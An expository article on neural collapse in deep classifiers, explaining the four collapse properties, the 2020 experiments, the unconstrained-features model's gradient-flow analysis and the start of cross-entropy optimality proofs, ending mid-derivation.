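# Why Neural Collapse Emerges: Unconstrained-Features Models and Other Theoretical Explanations

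## What neural collapse is and how it was found in 2020

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in the last layer of neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as networks that label photographs. It emerges when training continues after the network already labels every training example correctly. The network's internal representations of the examples then contract to one point per class, and these points settle into the most symmetrical arrangement possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Nothing in the training procedure explicitly imposes this symmetry, and mathematicians have since offered several explanations for the pattern.

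### Networks, losses and the terminal phase

A classification network consists of a feature map and a linear classifier. The feature map $h$ passes an input $x$ through many layers to produce a list of $d$ numbers, the features $h(x)$. The classifier is the last layer. It has a matrix $W$, with one row $w_k$ of $d$ weights for each of the $K$ classes, and a bias $b$, with one number per class. It computes $K$ scores, $z = Wh(x) + b$, and the network assigns $x$ to the class with the highest score. The training set has $n$ examples of each class, $N = Kn$ in all.

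Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an example of class $y$ it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

The fraction works as the probability that the network gives to the right class. It is always below 1, so the loss is always above zero. With ten classes, if the right score leads each of the others by 1, the label is already correct but the loss is still 1.46. A lead of 5 brings it down to 0.059 and a lead of 10 to 0.0004. A network with no errors can therefore keep lowering its loss, if only by multiplying all its scores by a larger and larger constant. Squared loss is instead $\lVert z - e_y \rVert^2$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and it reaches exactly zero when the scores equal that vector.

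Most practitioners add weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. They then minimise the total $\mathcal{L}$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where the step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and momentum, a running sum of past gradients, smooths the updates. Theorists often replace the steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow $d\theta/dt = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$.

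An epoch is one pass through the training set. At some epoch the training error, the share of training examples the network misclassifies, falls to about zero. Papyan and colleagues call everything after that point the terminal phase of training. By 2020 it was already standard practice to continue training into this phase, even though the network had almost no mistakes left to correct.

### The four properties

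Write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the average of these over the class, and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes. The centred class mean is $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$, and the matrix $M$ has $m_1, \dots, m_K$ as its columns. Two covariance matrices separate the spread inside classes from the spread between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c,i} (h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} m_c m_c^\top .$$

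Neural collapse is the joint appearance of four properties as training proceeds.

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. All examples of a class end up with the same features.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the lengths $\lVert m_c \rVert$ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two centred means tends to $-1/(K-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality: $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert_F - M/\lVert M\rVert_F \to 0$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each class's weight vector points the same way as its centred mean.
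- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean $\mu_c$ lies closest to $h(x)$.

The shape in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Its standard form is the set of columns of the $K \times K$ matrix

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ the column of ones. Each column has length 1. Any rotated and rescaled copy $\alpha U M^\star$ also counts, with $\alpha > 0$ and $U$ a $d \times K$ matrix satisfying $U^\top U = I$.

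For any $K$ vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is $K$ plus the sum of the cosines over all $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs. This squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(K-1)$. In a simplex ETF, every cosine equals this minimum, so the $K$ directions are equally far apart and as far apart as possible.

For three classes the cosine is $-1/2$, so the class means sit 120 degrees apart in a plane, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The matrix $M^\star$ gives these corners as $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$ and its two rearrangements, which lie in the plane where the three coordinates sum to zero. For four classes the cosine is $-1/3$ and the angle is about 109.5 degrees, which places the means at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$, the angle is about 96.4 degrees, and the figure needs nine dimensions. As $K$ grows,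 the angle approaches 90 degrees.

### Measuring collapse

No finite training run reaches the limit, so researchers track quantities that would be exactly zero there. Papyan and colleagues used the six in this table, and most later work uses these or close variants.

| Property | Quantity, zero at perfect collapse |
|---|---|
| NC1 | $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+})/K$ |
| NC2, equal lengths | standard deviation of the lengths $\lVert m_c\rVert$, divided by their average |
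| NC2, equal angles | standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of centred means |
| NC2, widest angles | average of $\lvert \cos(m_c, m_{c'}) + 1/(K-1)\rvert$ over pairs |
| NC3 | $\lVert W^\top/\lVert W\rVert_F - M/\lVert M\rVert_F \rVert_F^2$ |
| NC4 | share of examples on which the classifier and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

In the NC1 quantity, $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions where the class means differ and is zero along the others. The result is a ratio of noise to signal. Suppose ten class means form a simplex, and the features around each mean have a standard deviation in every direction equal to one tenth of the mean's distance from the centre. The measure is then 0.081. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses the simpler ratio $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$,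 which would be 5.12 in the same example with $d = 512$. The values differ because the pseudoinverse discards scatter in directions where the class means do not differ. Both quantities are zero at perfect collapse, but only a zero ratio of traces guarantees that $\Sigma_W$ is zero.

The NC3 quantity ranges from 0, when the weights and means are proportional, to 4, when they point in opposite directions, and is about 2 when they are unrelated. Kothapalli's (2022) review of the early theory, *Neural Collapse*, instead tests whether the product of the weights and the means has the form of $M^\star$. This test is weaker. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product can have this form when the means and the weights separately do not.

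Zhao and colleagues trained a small residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using SGD and settings modelled on the 2020 recipe. By their versions of the measures, NC1 finished at 0.05, NC2 at 0.29 and NC3 at 0.35, down 99.3%, 63.0% and 75.1% from their values at initialisation. NC1 came close to its limit, while the other two stopped well short. Because each measure has its own scale, no agreed threshold separates a collapsed network from an uncollapsed one. They also found that NC4 holds whenever training accuracy nears 100%, whether or not the other three do, so it is poor evidence for collapse on its own.

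### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues wanted to study networks as they are ordinarily trained. They used seven standard image datasets: MNIST and SVHN (digits), FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet. On each they trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, three families that had won image-recognition contests. They used deeper networks for harder datasets, with ResNet ranging from 18 to 152 layers. They cut MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet down to equal numbers of examples per class (600 for ImageNet) and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the images.

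The team trained every network on cross-entropy loss, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, with two tenfold cuts in the learning rate. They tried 10 starting learning rates for each ImageNet network and 25 for each of the others, for a total of 480 trained models. From each sweep they kept the model with the lowest test error at the last epoch, which left 21 networks, one for each pairing of dataset and architecture family. They took the terminal phase to begin at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because some of the datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit.

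The measures fell as training proceeded. The class means became more equal in length, as did the weight vectors, and the cosines between pairs in each set approached $-1/(K-1)$. The distance between the rescaled weights and means shrank, and the classifier's predictions on test images matched the nearest-mean rule more often. Papyan and colleagues stress that the process continues past zero error, and that NC1 continues well after the terminal phase begins. They published these results as curves, not tables, so the paper shows the direction of the change but gives no single figure for how much of each fall came after zero error.

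They do give numbers for test accuracy, the share of unseen images that a network labels correctly. Each cell below shows this percentage at the first epoch with zero training error and then at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
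| CIFAR10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet lost 2.66 points. These exceptions are all on datasets with the most classes. The gains may be slightly overstated, because choosing the learning rate by test error at the last epoch favours runs that finish well. Papyan and colleagues also measured how much an image must change before the network labels it differently, and found that most of the improvement in this robustness came during the terminal phase.

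They took all this as a sign that collapse is good for a network. Others have disputed this. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found settings where more collapse on the training data went with worse test results. The dispute does not affect the finding that networks with millions of parameters, of different designs and trained on different images, approached the same geometric figure.

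### Half of the pattern implies the other half

Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold, and the classifier is the best one for the features it receives, then NC3 and NC4 must follow. They proved this for two definitions of "best", but they did not prove that collapse happens.

In the least-squares version the features stay fixed, and $W$ and $b$ minimise the average squared loss. This is ordinary linear regression from the features to the label vectors $e_y$, and Papyan and colleagues took its solution from a 1990 paper by Webb and Lowe:

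$$W = \tfrac{1}{K} M^\top \Sigma_T^{+}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1} - W\mu_G, \qquad \Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B .$$

The factor $\frac{1}{K}M^\top$ is the covariance between labels and features, and $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance of the features.

Now assume NC1. Then $\Sigma_W = 0$, so $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}MM^\top$. The factors of $K$ cancel and

$$W = M^\top (MM^\top)^{+} = M^{+}.$$

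The weights are the pseudoinverse of the matrix of centred means, which in general is not proportional to $M^\top$.

NC2 closes that gap. Let $r$ be the common length of the centred means. The simplex shape gives

$$M^\top M = r^2\,\tfrac{K}{K-1}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

The matrix in brackets is a projection, with eigenvalues 1 ($K-1$ times) and 0 (once). So $M$ stretches every direction that it does not send to zero by the same factor, whose square is $r^2K/(K-1)$. For such a matrix the pseudoinverse is the transpose divided by that square, and therefore

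$$W = \alpha M^\top, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K-1}{K r^2}.$$

Each weight vector is a positive multiple of its class mean, and this is NC3.

For NC4, put $W$ and $b$ into the score of class $c$:

$$z_c = \alpha \langle m_c,\, h - \mu_G \rangle + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

The squared distance from $h$ to the class mean expands to

$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \mu_G \rVert^2 - 2\langle m_c,\, h-\mu_G\rangle + \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

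The first term does not depend on the class, and by NC2 neither does the last. The class with the largest inner product, and so the highest score, is therefore the class with the nearest mean.

For networks trained on cross-entropy, as they are in practice, Papyan and colleagues started from a 2018 theorem of Soudry and colleagues. The theorem says that for almost every set of fixed features that a linear classifier can separate without error, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights toward the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ among those that score the right class at least 1 above every other on every example. Under NC1 the examples of a class coincide, so only $K(K-1)$ conditions remain, one for each ordered pair of classes. Averaging these conditions, with features measured from the global mean, gives the single inequality $\mathrm{tr}(WM)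 \ge K-1$. The smallest matrix that satisfies it is $\alpha M^\top$, with the same $\alpha$ as before. Under NC2 this matrix also meets each of the original conditions with equality, so it solves the full problem. Least squares and maximum margin therefore give the same weights once the features have collapsed, and the nearest-mean rule follows as above.

### What the theorems take as given

Both theorems hold the features fixed, while NC1 and NC2 concern how the features move during training. Papyan and colleagues also arrived at the simplex through an idealised design problem. A designer places $K$ class means within distance 1 of the origin, random Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ blurs each one, and a linear classifier has to recover the class. When the noise is small, nearly all errors come from confusing the two closest means, so the designer should make the smallest distance between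 means as large as possible. The simplex ETF does this, with every pair at squared distance $2K/(K-1)$, and the paper proves that only it and its rotations make the probability of error shrink at the fastest rate as $\sigma \to 0$. But this argument assumes that the noise is already almost gone, which is NC1, and that the means are chosen to minimise classification error, whereas gradient descent lowers a training loss. Papyan and colleagues left the question of why training reaches the same solution to future research.

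A low training loss cannot by itself explain neural collapse. Under squared loss, suppose each class has collapsed to a point, but the points form an uneven shape, such as a long thin triangle for $K = 3$. As long as the centred means span $K-1$ dimensions, the weights $W = M^{+}$ still give every example a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest, so the loss is zero without NC2. NC1 is also unnecessary when $d$ exceeds $K-1$, because the examples of a class can then vary along directions that don't affect the scores. Under cross-entropy, once the features are linearly separable, scaling up a separating classifier drives the loss toward zero, whatever the shape of the clusters.

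A network can fit the training data in many ways, so something must favour the collapsed solution. Weight decay, which penalises some fits more than others, and the path that gradient descent takes during training are both candidates. The layers below the classifier might also matter, although the earliest explanations left them out and treated the features as free variables, an approach known as the unconstrained-features model.

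## Late 2020: a model in which the features are free variables

In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (November 2020), Mixon, Parshall and Pi removed every layer below the classifier and let gradient descent change the features of the training examples directly. They called this the unconstrained-features model, or UFM. Collapse also appears in it when training starts near zero, and the model is simple enough that they could work out much of the reason by hand.

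### The model

Collect the features of all $N$ training examples as the columns of a $d \times N$ matrix $H$, and the label vectors $e_y$ as the columns of a $K \times N$ matrix $Y$. In a network, $H$ depends on the parameters of all the earlier layers. In the UFM its entries are variables in their own right, and the problem is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(H,W,b) = \tfrac12 \lVert WH + b\mathbf{1}_N^\top - Y\rVert_F^2$$

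over $H$, $W$ and $b$ together. This is half the sum of the squared losses of the $N$ examples, with no weight decay. The case that Mixon and colleagues simulated has three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions, which makes 135 variables in $H$, 45 in $W$ and 3 in $b$.

The model is also equivalent to a two-layer linear network, meaning one with no nonlinear step between its layers. The network's input for the $i$-th example is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so the first layer, with weight matrix $H$, outputs the $i$-th column of $H$. The second layer has weight matrix $W$. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses this equivalence to apply methods from the older theory of linear networks.

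### The case for it, and what it leaves out

Tirer and Bruna (2022) argue in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* that modern networks have enough parameters to adapt their feature map to almost any training data, even noise. If the lower layers can produce whatever features minimise the loss, their details should matter little, and one can study the features that are best for the classifier. The 2020 experiments also suggest this, since VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks approached the same geometric arrangement on seven datasets. The loss and the linear classifier, which all these networks share, are obvious candidates for a common cause.

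Taken literally, the assumption is too strong. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters and 512 features. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, its feature matrix has 25.6 million entries, so the network cannot reach most such matrices. The model needs only that the network can reach the matrices the loss leads to, by roughly the path that free features would take. Collapsed features are a modest requirement because they consist of one point per class.

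Inputs and architecture disappear from the model, and with them the way a network's parameters tie its examples together. Let $\theta$ be the parameters below the classifier and $J_i = \partial h_i/\partial\theta$ the sensitivity of the $i$-th example's features to them. Gradient flow on a real network moves those features according to

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_i J_j^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j},$$

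so a change that helps one image also shifts the features of others, usually most of all those of similar images. The UFM puts the identity in place of $J_iJ_i^\top$ and zero in place of every other product. Each example then moves on its own. One consequence is that shuffling the labels among the images leaves the problem unchanged up to the order of the columns, so the model gives the same collapse for randomly labelled photographs as for correctly labelled ones.

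The model also has no function $h(x)$ to apply to a new image, so it cannot be used to predict test accuracy, and NC4 is defined only for the training examples. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) reports that in shallow networks with real inputs, collapse does depend on the dimension of the data, the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Zero loss does not single out collapse

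Squared loss can reach zero without NC1 or NC2. Mixon and colleagues proved that this is also true in the UFM, where the collapsed points are only some of the zero-loss points.

Collapsed points are a small subset of the zero-loss points. With $K=n=3$ and $d=15$, there are 183 variables and zero loss imposes 27 equations, one for each score, so the zero-loss points form a 156-dimensional set. The collapsed ones form a 43-dimensional set, with 27 dimensions for rotating the triangle of class means in feature space, 1 for rescaling it and 15 for shifting its centre, after which the loss fixes $W$ and $b$. The gradient vanishes at every zero-loss point, so gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches, and a point picked at random from the 156-dimensional set is almost certainly not collapsed. Tirer and Bruna report that gradient descent from random starting values typically ends at an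 uncollapsed point.

Any explanation within this model must therefore depend on the path that training takes. Mixon and colleagues considered paths that begin with $H$, $W$ and $b$ all near zero.

### Growth from a small start

Write $r_{i,c} = Wh_{i,c} + b - e_c$ for the error in the scores of the $i$-th example of class $c$. Gradient flow on the UFM is

$$h_{i,c}' = -W^\top r_{i,c}, \qquad W' = -\sum_{i,c} r_{i,c}h_{i,c}^\top, \qquad b' = -\sum_{i,c} r_{i,c},$$

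where the prime means the derivative with respect to time. While $W$ and $H$ are tiny, the term $Wh_{i,c}$ is a product of two tiny quantities, and Mixon and colleagues dropped it. In the modified flow that remains, the bias no longer depends on anything else, and it follows

$$b(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Nt}}{K}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

With nine examples, it is within about 1% of its limit of $1/3$ for each class by time 0.5. By then, the classifier has learned only the average label.

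Put $b = \frac1K\mathbf{1}$ into the modified flow, let $\bar w$ be the average of the $K$ weight vectors, and recall that $m_c$ is the centred class mean. Then

$$h_{i,c}' = w_c - \bar w, \qquad w_c' = n\,m_c .$$

Each example's features drift in the direction of the weight vector for its class, measured from the average weight vector. Each weight vector drifts in the direction of its class mean, measured from the global mean. The two processes reinforce each other. Averaging the equation for $h_{i,c}$ over a class gives $m_c' = w_c - \bar w$, and from this

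$$\left(w_c - \bar w + \sqrt n\, m_c\right)' = \sqrt n\left(w_c - \bar w + \sqrt n\, m_c\right),$$

$$\left(w_c - \bar w - \sqrt n\, m_c\right)' = -\sqrt n\left(w_c - \bar w - \sqrt n\, m_c\right).$$

The sum grows like $e^{\sqrt n t}$ and the difference decays at the same rate, so the weights align with the class means, which is NC3. The spread of the examples around their class means keeps its initial value, as do $\mu_G$ and $\bar w$. Because the class means grow exponentially, the spread soon becomes negligible relative to them, which produces NC1 in the model.

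The part of the starting point that grows lies in the subspace

$$\mathcal{T} = \left\{(H,W) : h_{i,c} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,w_c \text{ for every } i \text{ and } c,\ \ \textstyle\sum_c w_c = 0\right\}.$$

Let $\Pi_{\mathcal T}$ denote the projection onto $\mathcal{T}$ and $\Pi_{\mathcal T^\perp}$ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. Mixon and colleagues proved that for all $t \ge 0$ the modified flow satisfies

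$$\left\lVert (H(t),W(t)) - e^{\sqrt n\,t}\,\Pi_{\mathcal T}(H_0,W_0)\right\rVert \le e^{1/(K\sqrt n)}\left\lVert \Pi_{\mathcal T^\perp}(H_0,W_0)\right\rVert .$$

The constant on the right allows for the short period before the bias settles.

With $K=n=3$ and $d=15$, $\mathcal{T}$ has 30 of the 180 dimensions of $(H,W)$, so a random starting point has about a sixth of its squared length there. By time 4 the modified flow has magnified that part about a thousandfold and the rest by at most a factor of 1.21, so the rest is less than 0.3% of the part in $\mathcal{T}$. But dropping $Wh$ is justified only while $W$ and $H$ are small, so they must start small enough to remain small after growing a thousandfold. A smaller start gives the part in $\mathcal{T}$ more time to dominate before the approximation fails.

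None of this produces the simplex, because all the $m_c$ grow at the same rate, so a triangle of class means that starts long and thin stays that way. The equal angles of NC2 come from the term that the modified flow omits.

### The subspace that the full flow never leaves

Now restore the full flow, and suppose that it starts exactly in $\mathcal{T}$ with a bias that is the same for every class. Call this set

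$$\mathcal{S} = \left\{(H,W,b) : (H,W)\in\mathcal{T},\ b = \beta\mathbf{1} \text{ for some number } \beta\right\}.$$

Mixon and colleagues proved that $\mathcal{S}$ is invariant, meaning that a flow that starts in it stays in it. The calculation is short. In $\mathcal{S}$, all examples of a class have the same features, and hence the same error, so $r_{i,c}$ is the $c$-th column of

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}WW^\top + \beta\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - I .$$

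There are three things to check.

- Features and weights. The sum over examples in the equation for $W$ has $n$ equal terms per class, which gives $W' = -\sqrt n\,QW$. Since $Q$ is symmetric, the weight vector of class $c$ changes by $w_c' = -\sqrt n\,W^\top Q e_c$, and each example's features change by $h_{i,c}' = -W^\top Qe_c$. The relation $h_{i,c} = w_c/\sqrt n$ therefore persists.
- The sum of the weight vectors. Because $\mathbf{1}^\top W = 0$, we have $\mathbf{1}^\top Q = (K\beta-1)\mathbf{1}^\top$, and so $\mathbf{1}^\top W' = -\sqrt n\,(K\beta-1)\mathbf{1}^\top W = 0$.
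- The bias. Here $b' = -nQ\mathbf{1} = n(1-K\beta)\mathbf{1}$, which changes every class's bias by the same amount and takes $\beta$ to $1/K$.

Substituting $Q$ into $W' = -\sqrt n\,QW$, the term with $\beta$ vanishes because $\mathbf{1}^\top W=0$, and what is left is an equation for $W$ alone:

$$W' = \sqrt n\,W - WW^\top W .$$

The first term on the right is the exponential growth from before. The second is cubic in $W$, so it is negligible near the origin and acts as a brake once the weights become large. To see where growth stops, let $G = WW^\top$, the $K\times K$ matrix of inner products between weight vectors. It satisfies $G' = 2\sqrt n\,G - 2G^2$. The right-hand side has the same eigenvectors as $G$, so the eigenvectors never change, and each eigenvalue $x$ evolves separately:

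$$x' = 2x(\sqrt n - x).$$

An eigenvalue that starts above zero tends to $\sqrt n$. One eigenvalue is always zero, with eigenvector $\mathbf{1}$, because the weight vectors sum to zero. If the other $K-1$ start above zero, as they do for almost every start in $\mathcal{S}$ when $d \ge K-1$, then

$$WW^\top \to \sqrt n\left(I - \tfrac1K\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

Apart from scale, this is the matrix of inner products of a simplex ETF. The features are $w_c/\sqrt n$, so they also form a simplex ETF, and the loss tends to zero. Mixon and colleagues call this endpoint strong neural collapse because it also fixes the simplex's size, its centre and the bias, which the four original properties do not determine.

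The brake makes the angles between the class means equal. If the class means are too close together in some direction, that direction has a small eigenvalue, which keeps growing after the larger ones level off, until all the eigenvalues are equal.

### Three classes with three examples each

For $K=n=3$ the equation is $x' = 2x(\sqrt3 - x)$, with solution

$$x(t) = \frac{\sqrt3}{1 + \left(\sqrt3/x_0 - 1\right)e^{-2\sqrt3\,t}} .$$

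An eigenvalue that starts at $x_0=0.01$ reaches half its limit when $e^{2\sqrt3\,t} = \sqrt3/0.01 - 1 \approx 172.2$, which gives $t \approx 5.149/3.464 \approx 1.49$. If the other non-zero eigenvalue starts at 0.001, it reaches half its limit at $t \approx 2.15$. The table shows both eigenvalues over time, together with $\sqrt{x_1/x_2}$, which measures how stretched the triangle of class means is (1 for an equilateral triangle).

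| Time | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Stretch of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.031 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 1.482 | 0.642 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.723 | 1.645 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.729 | 1.00 |

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already derived the same formula for the S-shaped curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). The formula describes how a linear network learns each independent pattern in its data, and they found that it approximated learning from random starting weights reasonably well.

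In this example, the features of each class are identical throughout training, and only NC2 takes time to develop. In real networks, however, Papyan and colleagues saw NC1 continue to improve long after the training error had reached zero, whereas in the model a small initialization makes the spread within classes negligible before the loss has fallen much.

### The simulation, and why the starting scale matters

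Random starting values do not lie in $\mathcal{S}$, so Mixon and colleagues tested the idea by running gradient descent on the UFM with $K=n=3$ and $d=15$. They started from $b=0$ and random $W$ and $H$, each with Frobenius norm $\varepsilon$, and repeated the run with smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$. At each step they measured how far $WW^\top$, $H$ and $b$ were from their values under strong neural collapse. The final errors depended heavily on $\varepsilon$, and Kothapalli, who reproduces the curves, describes them as orders of magnitude larger for starts further from zero. As $\varepsilon$ shrank, the whole path stayed closer to $\mathcal{S}$.

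Kothapalli suggests that the large errors may come from gradient descent getting stuck at saddle points. But a run stuck at a saddle still has a positive loss, and Tirer and Bruna describe the typical endpoint as a point of zero loss that has not collapsed. Two exact consequences of the full flow fit that description better. Let $D$ be the matrix of deviations $h_{i,c}-\mu_c$ of the examples from their class means. Then

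$$D' = -W^\top W D, \qquad \left(W^\top W - HH^\top\right)' = 0 .$$

By the first equation, deviations shrink only in the directions that the classifier uses. With three classes, it uses about two of the 15 feature dimensions, and scatter in the other 13 hardly changes. For a small random start, a rough estimate of the norm of the scatter remaining in $H$ is $0.76\,\varepsilon$, compared with a final norm of 1.86 for $H$ itself. This leaves about 4% scatter for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 0.4% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however long training continues.

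By the second equation, any initial mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $HH^\top$ is permanent. The two matrices are equal under strong neural collapse, so gradient flow can reach that state only if they start equal. Garrod and colleagues point out that small initialization leaves this mismatch close to zero. Conversely, strong collapse must follow if the matrices are equal, the loss is zero and $b=\frac1K\mathbf{1}$. Starting near the origin comes close to meeting all these conditions, which explains the simulations without appealing to saddles.

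### Where the proof stops

The exact theorem covers only flows that begin inside $\mathcal{S}$, where the features of each class already coincide and the weights match the class means. A random start lies in $\mathcal{S}$ with probability zero. The theorem about random starts concerns the modified flow, which is accurate only while $W$ and $H$ are tiny. Mixon and colleagues did not prove that the true flow passes from one regime to the other and ends near collapse, though their simulations suggest that it does. Ji and colleagues (2021) listed this theory under modified training dynamics when they compared the early theories in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*.

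Progress on this gap has been slow. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, still wrote that "a significant gap remains" in understanding how the UFM trains, even with equal class sizes and squared loss. Their closed-form solution assumes an initialization aligned with the labels. With equal class sizes, this initialization is already a small, exact simplex, and gradient flow only enlarges it. Garrod and colleagues allow uneven initial sizes along the aligned directions, and have since proved convergence to collapse under cross-entropy from another special family of initializations.

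The argument also differs from ordinary practice because it relies on features that start close to zero. Standard random initialisation scales the weights so that signals neither fade nor explode from layer to layer, which means a new network's features are not close to zero. The model also lacks the cross-entropy loss and weight decay used in the 2020 experiments.

Each of these would weaken the dependence on the start. The difference $W^\top W - HH^\top$ stays constant under cross-entropy too, but there the weights and features grow without limit once every example is correctly classified, and a fixed difference between growing matrices matters less and less. Weight decay acts more directly. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on both $W$ and $H$, the equation for the deviations becomes

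$$D' = -\left(W^\top W + \lambda I\right)D,$$

so scatter decays in every direction, including those that the classifier ignores, and the mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $HH^\top$ decays like $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

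## 2020 to 2021: proofs that the simplex minimises cross-entropy

Collapsed and uncollapsed features can both reach zero squared loss, so Mixon and colleagues had to look for an explanation in the path of gradient flow. For cross-entropy, four groups proved between December 2020 and February 2021 that if the lengths of the features and weights are capped, the collapsed simplex has a lower loss than any other arrangement. This argument is more direct, since it uses two standard inequalities and no analysis of training.

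### Why the lengths need a limit

The cross-entropy of an example of class $c$ depends only on the gaps between its own score and the rival scores:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_k)}\Big).$$

Scaling up the scores of an error-free network always lowers its cross-entropy loss. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, point out that the loss therefore has no minimiser in any family of functions that can separate the classes and freely rescale its outputs. They list three ways to get a meaningful answer: follow a particular training algorithm, restrict the norms, or expand the loss to higher order. For deep networks, they restrict the norms.

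The table gives the average loss for two arrangements of three classes in a plane. The class directions are 120 degrees apart in the simplex and at 0, 90 and 180 degrees in the lopsided arrangement. In both, each weight vector points the same way as the features of its class. The norm product is the length of a feature vector times the length of a weight vector.

| Norm product | Simplex | 0, 90 and 180 degrees |
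|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.0049 | 0.0243 |
| 5.6 | 0.00045 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | 0.0000006 | 0.00006 |

The simplex is better in every row. But the lopsided arrangement at a norm product of 5.6 is as good as the simplex at 4, and if its norm product grows enough, it beats any simplex of fixed size. The two shapes can therefore be compared only at equal norm products.

### The lower bound

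This derivation closely follows *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021). Let every class have $n$ examples, with $\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert \le \rho_H$ and $\lVert w_c\rVert \le \rho_W$. We leave out the bias for now. As before, $\bar w$ is the average weight vector and $m_c$ is the centred class mean.

Begin with one example of class $c$ and average its gaps over the $K-1$ rival classes:

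$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne c}\langle w_c - w_k,\, h_{i,c}\rangle = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\langle w_c-\bar w,\, h_{i,c}\rangle .$$

Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The exponential is convex, so replacing each of the $K-1$ gaps by their average can only lower the loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} \ge \log\Big(1+(K-1)\exp\big(-\tfrac{K}{K-1}\langle w_c-\bar w,\, h_{i,c}\rangle\big)\Big).$$

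The function $t\mapsto\log(1+(K-1)e^{-t})$ is convex too. Jensen's inequality therefore applies again, this time to the average over all $N$ examples, and gives

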